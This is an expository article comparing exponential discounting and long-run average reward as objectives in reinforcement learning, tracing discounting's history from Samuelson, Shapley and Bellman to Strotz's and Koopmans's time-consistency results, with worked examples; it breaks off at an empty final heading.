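# Exponential discounting and long-run average reward as objectives for learning agents, and how well they describe human choices over time

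## What are the two objectives, and when do they disagree?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to collect reward. Rewards are numbers that arrive at different times, so the agent needs a rule for adding them up. Two rules are standard. Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The average-reward criterion weights all rewards equally and ranks ways of acting by their long-run reward per step. Both rules also serve as theories of how people and animals behave. Economists have modelled human patience with exponential discounting since the 1930s, and biologists have long described foraging animals as maximising food per unit of time.

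### The setting

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The probabilities of the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. For example, the state might be a self-driving car's position and the action a direction of travel, or the state might be a patient's health and the action a choice of medicine (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent usually starts without knowing the probabilities and has to improve its policy from experience.

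Researchers call a task episodic if it ends and the next one starts afresh, as with games of chess. A continuing task has no natural end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, list routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre as examples of continuing tasks.

In an episodic task with a fixed number of steps, the plain total of rewards is always finite, and as Chen and colleagues note, no discount factor is needed. However, the best action can depend on how much time is left. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds. In a continuing task, the plain total can fail to rank agents.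 If one agent earns 1 at every step and another earns 2, both totals grow without limit, so the plain total cannot show that the second agent is doing better. Discounting and averaging are two ways to solve this problem.

### The two formulas

The discounted sum of the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. (Where chance plays a part, the agent maximises the expected value of G.) The next reward counts in full, the one after it counts γ times as much, and each further step of delay multiplies the weight by γ again. If no reward is larger than 1, G can never exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ).

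That same quantity, 1/(1−γ), is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards keep much of their weight. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The weights shrink gradually, with no cutoff at the horizon. With γ = 0.9, the weight halves about every six and a half steps. Rewards ten or more steps away still carry about 35 per cent of the total weight, and rewards fifty or more steps away carry about 0.5 per cent. The horizon in clock time depends on how long each step lasts. With γ = 0.99, an agent that acts ten times a second has an effective horizon of ten seconds, while one that acts once a day has a horizon of over three months.

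The average reward of a policy is

g = the limit, as T grows, of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

again in expectation where chance plays a part. Here, as *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) puts it, all rewards matter equally, whenever the agent receives them. If every policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, g is also the same from every starting point. One consequence is that a payment which comes only once drops out. A single prize of 1,000 adds 1,000/T to the average, and that shrinks to nothing as T grows, whereas the same prize paid at once adds the full 1,000 to the discounted sum. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) draws the contrast in terms of costs: discounting weights early costs more heavily, so initial conditions matter, while the average depends only on how the policy behaves once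 it has settled down.

Since g is a single number for the whole run, an agent cannot use it to judge whether one state is better than another. Average-reward methods therefore also use the differential value of a state, which is how much more total reward the agent collects by starting there than by earning the average throughout.

### Two loops

Naik and colleagues illustrate the difference with a world that contains only one real choice. In a small version of it, an agent stands at a junction from which two loops lead out and back, each taking five steps. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step, and the right loop gives a reward of 2 on its last. No other step gives any reward. Each time the agent returns to the junction, it chooses again, and this continues forever.

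Going left every time brings a reward of 1 every five steps, or 0.2 per step, and going right every time brings 2 every five steps, or 0.4 per step. An agent that maximises the average therefore always goes right. The 2 comes at the end of the loop, which doesn't affect the average but does affect the differential values. The state one step before the 2 is worth 1.6 more than the junction, because the next step returns the agent to the junction with a reward of 2, which is 1.6 more than the average step brings.

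A discounting agent's choice depends on when each reward arrives. The reward of 1 on the left comes on the next step and has weight 1, while the reward of 2 on the right comes four steps later and has weight γ⁴. Both loops return the agent to the junction at the same moment, so later rewards count equally for either choice and the agent only has to compare 2γ⁴ with 1. It goes right only if γ exceeds 2^(−1/4), which is about 0.84. At γ = 0.8 the reward of 2 is worth only 0.82, so the agent always goes left and collects half the reward it could.

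Whether that is a mistake depends on what γ was meant to do. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that a policy is optimal only relative to a discount factor, and that when two discount factors lead to different policies, it is unclear which policy is "better". Going left is optimal at γ = 0.8 and going right is optimal at γ = 0.9. Saying that the agent with γ = 0.9 does better requires another standard, such as average reward.

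Now suppose the right loop takes twelve steps, with the 2 still on the last. If the agent chooses only once and receives nothing afterward, the 2 has weight γ¹¹, and an agent whose γ is above 2^(−1/11), or about 0.94, still takes it. The long-run average can't distinguish the loops in this case, because a single reward followed by endless zeros averages zero. If the agent returns to the junction repeatedly, the averages are 1/5 = 0.2 for the left loop and 2/12 ≈ 0.167 for the right, so it should go left. The right loop still gives twice as much reward per visit, but the agent could go round the left loop more than twice in the same time.

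| Loop | Average reward per step | Discounted value of one pass, γ = 0.8 | Discounted value of one pass, γ = 0.95 | Discounted value of endless repetition, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, 5 steps, pays 1 on the first | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 4.42 |
| Right, 5 steps, pays 2 on the last | 0.4 | 0.82 | 1.63 | 7.20 |
| Right, 12 steps, pays 2 on the last | 0.167 | 0.17 | 1.14 | 2.47 |

In the single choice, discounting lowers the value of a reward according to how long the agent waits for it. The average instead falls with every step an option takes, whether before or after the reward. If the left loop kept its reward of 1 on the first step but then took fifty steps to return to the junction, the discounted value of one pass would still be 1, while the average would fall to 0.02.

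Some learning methods explicitly subtract the opportunity cost of time, which is the reward the agent could have earned elsewhere while an action lasted. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which actions last for different lengths of time. It describes an earlier algorithm, SMART, that takes the reward from an action and subtracts the current estimate of the reward rate multiplied by the action's duration. In the twelve-step version, the best available rate is 0.2 per step, so the right loop scores 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 and the left loop scores 1 − 1 = 0. When both loops take five steps, the best rate is 0.4, so the right loop scores 2 − 2 = 0 and the left loop scores 1 − 2 = −1.

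In an endless run, the discounted sum does depend on the length of a loop, because a longer loop postpones every later reward. Going left for ever is worth 1/(1−γ⁵), and going round the twelve-step loop for ever is worth 2γ¹¹/(1−γ¹²). The left loop is worth more at every γ below 1. Multiplying both values by (1−γ⁵)(1−γ¹²)/(1−γ) shows why. The left loop's value becomes 1 + γ + … + γ¹¹, which has twelve terms, each at least γ¹¹. The right loop's value becomes 2(γ¹¹ + γ¹² + … + γ¹⁵), which amounts to ten terms, each at most γ¹¹. The threshold of 0.94 therefore applies only to the single choice, and the two objectives agree on the repeated twelve-step problem.

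The two objectives agree more generally when γ is high enough. Dewanto and Gallagher set out the standard result that (1−γ) times a policy's discounted value approaches its average reward as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the three loops, repeated forever, have scaled values of 0.204, 0.392 and 0.158, already close to their averages of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.167. In a world with finitely many states and actions, there is always some γ below 1 beyond which the best discounted policy also has the best average. This threshold depends on the world. For the two five-step loops it is about 0.84, but if both loops took a hundred steps, with the 1 still on the first step and the 2 on the last, it would be about 0.993.

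### What to want, what to compute, what people do

Arguments about discounting often mix up three separate questions: what an agent should want, what is convenient to compute, and what describes how people choose. The same symbol, γ, appears in all three.

Sometimes γ is part of the objective itself, and Dewanto and Gallagher give two such cases. The first is money, which earns interest, so a payment today is worth more than the same payment next year. In the second, a run may end at random for reasons the agent cannot influence, such as an engine failure or somebody switching a robot off. If the chance of this is 1−γ at every step, the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum, and γ is a measurable property of the task. For example, an agent at the junction, making a single choice between the left loop and the twelve-step right loop, should take the reward of 2 if the chance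 of a shutdown is 5 per cent per step and the reward of 1 if it is 10 per cent. The equivalence fails if the chance of stopping depends on where the agent is or what it does. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) likewise treats the discount factor as part of the objective.

Many tasks have no such feature, but researchers discount anyway. Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting and count it as part of the solution method, because it keeps sums finite and helps the calculations converge. For example, Castro observes that agents for the Atari video games, long a common test of learning programs, train with a γ below 1, while their published scores are undiscounted totals. He recommends that papers report the training and evaluation discount factors separately.

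There are practical reasons for the mismatch. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) reports tests of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with the undiscounted total as the goal. In principle the part of the program that estimates future reward should then use a discount factor of 1. In the tests the best value was always below 1, and setting it to 1 usually made performance worse. The best setting also varies with the task. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares small tasks, all scored on undiscounted reward over twelve steps, by how much an agent loses if it perfectly maximises a discounted sum instead. On one task low discount factors lost least. On another a middling value did, and no value at all recovered the best possible score. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization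 in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) holds that the discount factor should ideally come from the task, and concedes that the habit of lowering it for the sake of stable learning has blurred what it means. A γ of 0.99 in a published experiment is therefore weak evidence that anyone thinks rewards a few hundred steps away are unimportant. (Whether discounting can state a proper objective for large continuing tasks in the first place is in dispute, and Naik and colleagues say that it cannot.)

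Experiments are needed to test how well a discounting formula predicts people's choices between a smaller, sooner sum and a larger, later one. The formula's merits as a goal or a computing aid have no bearing on the result. Dewanto and Gallagher mention hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with delay and which many psychologists think fits people better, but set it aside because it lacks the convenient mathematical properties of the exponential. That is a good reason when choosing an algorithm, but it isn't evidence of how people discount. Likewise, a finding that people discount hyperbolically would not, by itself, be a reason to build a warehouse controller that does the same.

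## Why did exponential discounting become the standard?

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the exponential formula in 1937 in "A Note on Measurement of Utility", which economists usually treat as the foundation of modern discounting theory. But Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson was mainly trying to measure utility, the satisfaction a person gets from income. Ordinary purchases reveal which of two bundles of goods a person prefers, but not by how much. Choices about when to spend reveal more, because anyone who saves for next year has weighed a gain next year against a loss now.

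Samuelson imagined giving someone a sum of money to spend over a fixed period, with any unspent money earning interest at a rate r. He assumed that the person would maximise

J = ∫ U(x(t)) e^(−πt) dt

from the start of the period to its end. Here x(t) is spending at time t, U is the utility of that spending, and π is the constant rate at which the person discounts future utility. Over one unit of time the weight falls by a factor of e^(−π), which is the γ of reinforcement learning.

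A dollar saved until time t grows to e^(rt) dollars. Under the best plan, shifting a dollar between dates brings no gain, so marginal utility (the utility of one more dollar) must change over time in proportion to e^((π−r)t). If r equals π, marginal utility stays constant and so does spending. Samuelson therefore suggested measuring π by finding the interest rate at which a person spends evenly over time. Spending at other interest rates would then reveal the shape of U. Suppose π is 3 per cent a year and r is 5 per cent, and someone spends $1,000 a month at first and $1,200 a month ten years later. An extra dollar must then add e^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent, as much utility at the higher level of spending as at the lower.

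Samuelson put little faith in these assumptions. In passages Fievet quotes, Samuelson made the discount rate constant "for simplicity" and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such an integral. He also worried that the formula makes satisfaction at each moment depend only on consumption at that moment. In Fievet's example, how much a diner values the first course may depend on whether there is a second. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, quote another of Samuelson's remarks, on the "arbitrariness" of the assumptions, and conclude that the formula is standard because it is easy to work with, since it follows neither from rationality nor from observed behaviour. Samuelson did notice that a person who reconsidered their plan partway through, discounting from the new date, would stick to it, an attractive property that Robert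 Strotz and Tjalling Koopmans later analysed.

### Games that can end at any step

In *Stochastic Games* (1953), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley arrived at the same weights without assuming any impatience. He studied games in which two players' moves determine both a payment and the position from which they play next. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, every step of such a game has some chance of ending it, whatever the players do. The game is therefore certain to end eventually, expected payoffs are finite, and each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current position.

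Suppose the game ends with constant probability 1−γ after each step. The players always receive the first reward, r₁. They receive the second with probability γ, since the game must continue after the first step, and the third with probability γ², since it must continue after the first two. The expected total is therefore r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which is the discounted sum. The expected number of steps played is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so under this reading the effective horizon is the average length of the game.

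According to a German review of Shapley's *Stochastic Games*, the value of a position comes from adding the immediate payment to the values of the possible next positions, each multiplied by its probability. These probabilities sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the game ends. Shapley's equation has no discount factor, but if the chance of ending is always the same, the probability of continuing can be factored out as γ. *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets* (Dohmen and Trivedi, 2023) accordingly credits Shapley with introducing exponential discounting.

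Under this reading, choices alone can't separate impatience from risk. An agent that discounts by 0.95 per step and faces a 5 per cent chance of termination at each step makes the same choices as a more impatient agent that discounts by 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and faces no risk. This equivalence holds only if the chance of termination is constant and known, since uncertainty about it produces a different discount curve.

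The chance of survival can also depend on what the agent does. Bellman's *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) describes a machine that can work in either of two gold mines. Each use either extracts a fixed fraction of the mine's gold or wrecks the machine. Suppose the first mine yields 50 units with a 90 per cent chance of success, and the second yields 100 units with a 75 per cent chance. The second has the higher expected immediate gain, 75 units against 45. But if the plan is to use each mine once, starting with the first gives an expected total of 45 + 0.9 × 75 = 112.5 units, while starting with the second gives 75 + 0.75 × 45 = 108.75. Bellman's rule is to choose the mine with the higher ratio of expected gain to the chance of losing the machine, which is 450 for the first and 300 for the second. No single γ describes this problem, because the choice of mine changes the machine's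 chance of survival.

### Bellman's one-step recursion

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, wanted a practical way to plan long sequences of decisions. Comparing every possible sequence quickly becomes impractical, because with two actions at each of 50 steps there are about a thousand trillion sequences. Bellman's principle of optimality is that, whatever the first decision, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the resulting state. A planner therefore needs only a rule for what to do in each state.

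Exponential discounting suits this approach because the discounted sum contains a copy of itself:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …)

The bracket is the discounted sum as it will look one step later, with the same weights. The best achievable value of a state s, written V(s), therefore satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [r(s,a) + γ × expected V(next state)]

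where r(s,a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. The hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't repeat in this way. Taking out a factor of 1/2 from the second weight onward leaves 1, 2/3, 1/2, which is a different sequence. A planner that wanted to keep the original weights would have to track how much time had passed as well as the state.

With a fixed number of steps, the planner still needs a separate value function for each number of steps remaining. Bellman therefore found it useful to study a "fictitious infinite process", in which the same value function applies at every step. But the total reward must be finite even though the process never ends. Discounting ensures this, because if no reward is larger than r_max, the discounted sum can't exceed r_max/(1−γ).

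Inventory research met the same difficulty. Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross (1954), in *On the Optimal Inventory Equation*, asked how much stock a firm should order when demand is uncertain. Their formulation, which followed an earlier paper by Arrow, Harris and Marschak, applied a constant discount factor to later ordering costs. Sasieni (1963), in *Some notes on long range inventory problems*, explains that every ordering policy costs an infinite amount over an infinite period, and gives a discount factor as the first of two ways to keep costs finite.

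### Why repeated updates converge

The Bellman equation defines V in terms of itself. One way to solve it is to guess a value for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side, and use the results as the next guesses. When γ is below 1, applying this update to any two sets of guesses multiplies the largest difference between them at any state by γ or less. Mathematicians call an update with this property a contraction.

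To prove this, let V and W be two sets of guesses that differ by at most D in any state. For a given state and action, both updates use the same reward, and their expected next values differ by at most D. Multiplying those values by γ means the action's scores differ by at most γD. The action that scores best under V therefore scores at most γD lower under W, so the best score under W is at most γD below the best score under V. The same argument with V and W swapped gives the other direction, so the updated values differ by at most γD.

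The equation therefore has only one solution. If two solutions differed by D, an update would leave both unchanged but also shrink the gap between them to at most γD, so D must be zero. After n sweeps, the error of any initial guess is at most γⁿ times its original size.

For example, take a machine that is either working or worn. A working machine earns 2 per step and has a 50 per cent chance of becoming worn for the next step. The owner of a worn machine can keep running it, which earns 1 and leaves it worn, or spend a step repairing it, which earns 0 and returns it to working order. Let γ be 0.9. The largest reward is 2, so no state can be worth less than 0 or more than 2/(1−0.9) = 20. Starting one set of guesses at 0 and another at 20 gives:

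| Sweeps | Low guesses (working, worn) | High guesses (working, worn) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 20, 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 2, 1 | 20, 19 | 18 |
| 2 | 3.35, 1.90 | 19.55, 18.10 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 4.36, 3.02 | 18.94, 17.60 | 14.58 |
| 10 | 9.29, 7.91 | 16.26, 14.88 | 6.97 |
| 50 | 13.73, 12.35 | 13.83, 12.45 | 0.10 |

The true values are about 13.79 and 12.41, and the best policy is to repair. Each sweep multiplies the gap by exactly 0.9 because the gap starts equal in both states. When the gap differs between states, averaging over next states can shrink it faster. By the third sweep, repair already has the higher estimated value, though the guesses are still far from the true values.

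Without discounting, the gap in this example would stay at 20 forever. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied an undiscounted recursion like this one and applied it to machine inspection and replacement. He proved that the best total over N steps grows like N times a constant, the long-run reward per step, which is 4/3 for the machine above. His proof assumed that every state could lead to every other in one step with at least some fixed positive probability. He noted that weaker conditions would be enough, provided the system didn't split into independent parts. The contraction proof needs no such condition, which made discounting the easier basis for a general theory.

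Most other discount curves lack this guarantee. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) points out that under hyperbolic discounting, the discount factor for each further step approaches 1 as the delay grows. With k = 1, it rises from 1/2 for the first step to 10/11 for the tenth. No fixed number below 1 bounds the factor at every step, so the standard infinite-horizon argument fails.

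### Learning from experience

Dynamic programming requires known probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) developed methods for learning predictions from experience by comparing each prediction with the next one, rather than waiting to compare it with the outcome as conventional methods do. In the discounted case, the prediction for a state should equal the reward that follows plus γ times the prediction for the next state, so the agent can correct any mismatch after a single step.

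In his 1989 Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, Chris Watkins asked how animals might learn from experience the optimal behaviour that behavioural ecologists calculated with dynamic programming. One answer was Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. After each step, it moves that estimate part of the way toward the reward plus the discount factor γ times the best estimate for the next state. Suppose the estimate is 10, the reward is 2, the best next estimate is 12 and γ is 0.9. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, and an agent that moves a tenth of the way revises its estimate to 10.28.

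On average, the target equals the result of a Bellman update, so the contraction pulls the estimates toward the right values. Dohmen and Trivedi state Watkins and Peter Dayan's 1992 theorem that Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its corrections shrink at a suitable rate. In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls two 1989 papers, written with Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, that connected Barto and Sutton's learning methods to dynamic programming. Reinforcement learning thus adopted a theory that already included the discount factor.

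Some researchers objected to discounting. Schwartz, in *Thinking Locally to Act Globally*, called it "a problematic practice" and complained that the available methods either relied on it or placed strong restrictions on the environment.

### Planning with a lower γ

Practitioners often plan with a discount factor γ lower than the one in their actual objective, because distant rewards are hard to estimate. Moghimi and colleagues list lower variance and smaller approximation errors among the benefits of discounting, and warn that learning becomes slow and unstable as γ approaches 1.

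Heavier discounting reduces the variance of the sum of rewards that an agent has to estimate. If each reward varies independently with a variance of 1, the discounted sum has a variance of 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²), which is about 5.3 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. If two actions differ by 1 in the next expected reward and have the same consequences afterward, the later rewards only add noise to the comparison. For the difference to be twice its standard error, an agent that compares average discounted sums needs about 42 trials of each action at γ = 0.9 and about 400 at γ = 0.99.

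Approximation errors accumulate in a similar way. Suppose an agent's value estimates violate the Bellman equation by at most ε in each state, perhaps because its model of the world is slightly wrong. The contraction property implies that the largest error in these estimates, E, is at most ε + γE, so E is at most ε/(1−γ). This bound is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 100ε at γ = 0.99.

A lower γ therefore acts as a regulariser: it makes the method less sensitive to noise but adds bias by neglecting distant rewards. A reward 20 steps away has a weight of 0.82 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.12 at γ = 0.9. How much this matters depends on the task. In the machine example, repair is the best choice at every γ above 2/3, so an owner whose objective uses γ = 0.99 loses nothing by planning with 0.9. An owner who plans with γ = 0.6, however, will never repair the machine, even with more data. A lower γ also shortens the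 calculation. If it starts from guesses of 0 and r_max/(1−γ), the gap between them falls below 0.01 after 73 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 986 at γ = 0.99.

### A fact about preferences or a setting to tune

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes economics as an "inference culture" and reinforcement learning as a "control culture". Economists who estimate models of decision-making try to recover people's objectives from data, while engineers usually take the objective as given and look for a policy that achieves it. For discounting, this means that an economist infers γ from observed behaviour, as Samuelson proposed to do with spending, while an engineer tries several values and keeps the one whose policy scores best.

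The economist's γ is a claim about a person, so it can be wrong, and it can also be hard to measure. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 now and $121 in two years. If utility is proportional to money, the yearly discount factor is about 0.91. If utility is the square root of money, the two payments have utilities of 10 and 11, and the factor is about 0.95. Both descriptions rank all single dated payments identically. Fievet cites a general result from 1982 by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein that the same preferences over time fit many pairs of discount rate and utility function. Spending spread over several dates can distinguish the two descriptions, but only under an assumption such as Samuelson's that people add up the utilities of different moments.

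Another problem is that choices about money can reflect the interest rate rather than the agent's patience. Miller and Yampolskiy show that an agent who can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate i will discount money by a factor of 1/(1+i) per period, however patient the agent is. At 5 per cent interest, that factor is about 0.95.

The γ an engineer chooses depends on the learning method and the data as well as the task. With a more accurate simulator or ten times as much training data, a higher γ may work best because estimates of distant rewards are less noisy, even if the goal and the patience of the people who set it have not changed.

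## Why does only exponential discounting keep plans consistent?

Suppose someone choosing between 10 on one day and 15 the next values each payment at its amount divided by (1 + delay in days), a simple form of hyperbolic discounting. If the 10 is available today, it is worth 10 and the 15 is worth 15/2 = 7.5, so they take the 10. If both payments are ten days later, the 10 is worth 10/11 ≈ 0.91 and the 15 is worth 15/12 = 1.25, so they plan to wait for the 15. As the days pass, both values rise, but the value of the 10 rises faster. One day before the 10 is due, both are worth 5. The next day the person takes the 10, although they have learned nothing new about the payments or the dates.

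An exponential discounter never does this. Ten days ahead, they compare 10γ¹⁰ with 15γ¹¹, and on the day itself they compare 10 with 15γ. Waiting is better in both comparisons if γ is above 2/3 and worse in both if γ is below it. This property is called time consistency, which means that a plan judged best now is still judged best when the time comes to carry it out. Robert Strotz (1955) proved in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that only exponential weights have this property if weights depend only on the delay from now.

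### Strotz's theorem

Let D(n) be the weight on a reward n steps away, with D(0) = 1. At each step, the agent applies the same weights again, counting n from the present. Suppose the agent can choose between a reward x that arrives in n steps and a reward y that arrives one step later.

Today the agent prefers x if D(n)x > D(n+1)y, or equivalently if x/y > D(n+1)/D(n). After n steps, x is available immediately, and the agent prefers it if x/y > D(1). If these two thresholds differ, some pair of rewards has a ratio between them, and the agent will reverse its choice on that pair. In the opening example, the thresholds are 11/12 and 1/2, and the ratio 10/15 lies between them.

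Consistency therefore requires D(n+1)/D(n) to equal D(1) for every n. If we call this ratio γ, then D(1) = γ, D(2) = γ², D(3) = γ³, and so on, so the weights are exponential. Conversely, if the weights are exponential, moving the present forward by m steps divides the weight of every remaining reward by γᵐ. Dividing every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how plans rank, so the plan that was best before is still best.

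Strotz's proof concerns a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period. Under the best plan, discounted marginal utility is the same at every date, so marginal utility must rise at the same rate as the weights fall. If the person replans later, the same condition applies, but each date is now closer and so has the weight for a shorter delay. One plan can meet the condition both times only if the weights fall at the same proportional rate at every delay. Strotz illustrates this with a person who divides their spending between 1957 and 1958. With exponential weights, the relative importance of the two years is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a person who chose the division in 1956 will keep to that decision in 1957.

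The theorem allows calendar dates to matter. Strotz might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, but this causes no reversals because the date affects his enjoyment in the same way whichever day he makes his plans. The theorem also doesn't require patience. An agent with γ = 0.01 is consistent even though it ignores almost everything beyond the next step.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

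Two other properties are easy to confuse with time consistency. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines all three and shows how they are related. Take three statements about one person:

- A: This Monday, they prefer 10 that day to 15 on Tuesday.
- B: This Monday, they prefer 10 next Monday to 15 next Tuesday.
- C: Next Monday, they prefer 10 that day to 15 on Tuesday.

Stationarity means that adding the same delay to both options doesn't change today's preference, so A is true exactly when B is. Time invariance means that preferences depend on the delay from the present, not the calendar date, so A is true exactly when C is. Time consistency means that the ranking of two dated payments doesn't change as time passes, so B is true exactly when C is. Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, if time invariance makes A equivalent to C and time consistency makes C equivalent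 to B, then A is equivalent to B, as stationarity requires. The same reasoning works for any amounts and dates, so an agent can have all three properties, one or none, but never exactly two.

| Agent | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts by the same γ at every date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Applies 1/(1 + delay) afresh each day | No | Yes | No |
| Discounts by γ = 0.9 this week and by γ = 0.5 from next week | Yes | No | No |
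| Gives a reward on day n the weight 1/(1 + n), counting from a fixed first day | No | No | Yes |

The agent whose γ drops from 0.9 to 0.5 plans this week to wait for the 15, because it calculates that the 15 will be worth 13.5 when the 10 is due. Next week, with the lower γ, it values the 15 at only 7.5 and takes the 10. It breaks its plan even though it discounts exponentially at every moment.

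Strotz assumed that weights depend only on delay, which amounts to assuming time invariance. Under this assumption, stationarity and consistency are equivalent, so many researchers have treated a failure of stationarity as evidence of inconsistency. That inference is invalid without the assumption, and in Halevy's experiments, students' choices often satisfied one property but not the other.

### Weights that change with age

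Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, drop the assumption of time invariance. At each age, their agent has a separate list of weights for all future dates. They prove that the agent's plans are consistent in every environment if and only if each later list is a rescaled copy of the first one over the remaining dates.

Rescaling all the weights doesn't change any ranking, so an agent stays consistent if its later list is a rescaled copy of its first. Conversely, suppose a consistent agent is indifferent between two dated rewards under its first list. It must still be indifferent under a later list, so both lists must give those two dates weights in the same ratio. The same argument applies to every pair of dates, so the later list must be a rescaled copy of the first. If the weights must also depend only on the delay from the present, they must be exponential, as in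 Strotz's theorem.

The first list can have any shape. The agent in the last row of the table has hyperbolic weights fixed to dates. On day 0, it prefers a reward of 10 that day to 15 on day 1. It also prefers 15 on day 11 to 10 on day 10, whether it chooses on day 0 or day 10. It becomes more patient with age, and Lattimore and Hutter note that people do too. Another consistent agent gives full weight to every reward up to a known final date and none to later rewards.

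But a horizon that moves forward with the agent can be disastrous. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the current reward and the next one. It can collect a single prize, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after and so on. The next prize is always larger, so the agent keeps waiting and never collects anything. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 values the first four options at 0.5, 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, 0.81 × 3/4 ≈ 0.61 and 0.729 × 4/5 ≈ 0.58, so it takes the third. Such failures require large changes in the weights. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that if the lists of weights are nearly consistent, for example because of rounding errors, the agent loses little as measured by its first list.

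Millner and Heal (2018) argue in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that groups face a choice between invariance and consistency. Suppose a planner averages the discounted utilities of two people whose discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5. The weights on a shared benefit are then 1, 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427 in successive periods, and the ratio between successive weights rises from 0.70 to 0.81. If the planner applies these weights afresh each period, its plans will be inconsistent. Keeping the original weight for each date makes the plans consistent, but by period 10 the patient person's utility has a weight of 0.35 and the impatient person's has 0.001 (before averaging). Millner and Heal conclude that a group's preferences can't be stationary unless one member dictates them, but that they can be consistent if they can depend on the date.

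### Koopmans's axioms

Strotz assumed that people add up weighted utilities. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, began with preferences over consumption programmes, which are endless lists of what someone consumes in each period. He made five assumptions:

- Continuity: small changes to a programme make only small changes to its utility.
- Sensitivity: changing consumption in the first period can make a programme better or worse.
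- No complementarity: trade-offs between some periods don't depend on consumption in others.
- Stationarity: if two programmes begin with the same consumption, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change which is preferred.
- Extremes: there is a best programme and a worst one.

Samuelson had already worried about the assumption of no complementarity, but the HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* describes stationarity as the most debatable of Koopmans's five axioms.

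Without complementarity between periods, a programme's utility is a sum v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + …, where xₜ is consumption in period t. By stationarity, putting the same consumption in front of two programmes doesn't change their ranking, so the sum v₂(x₁) + v₃(x₂) + … must rank programmes the same way as the original sum. Two such sums can agree on every comparison only if one is a rescaled copy of the other, apart from added constants. Ignoring those constants, v₂ is therefore γ times v₁, v₃ is γ times v₂, and so on, which gives exponential weights.

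γ must also be below 1. Otherwise a permanent improvement starting a million years from now would outweigh any loss before then. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, exclude this explicitly by requiring that a sufficiently remote future have little effect on preferences. They also correct a flaw in Koopmans's analysis, which never specified which programmes it covered and unintentionally implied that utility has an upper and lower limit. Koopmans thus derived impatience from conditions that don't mention it. The average-reward criterion escapes this conclusion because it violates sensitivity: changing the first reward has no effect on the long-run average.

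Koopmans's axioms all concern preferences at a single date, so they guarantee consistent plans only if preferences are also time invariant. The agent whose γ drops from 0.9 to 0.5 satisfies the axioms every day and still reverses its plan.

### Axioms for reward-maximising agents

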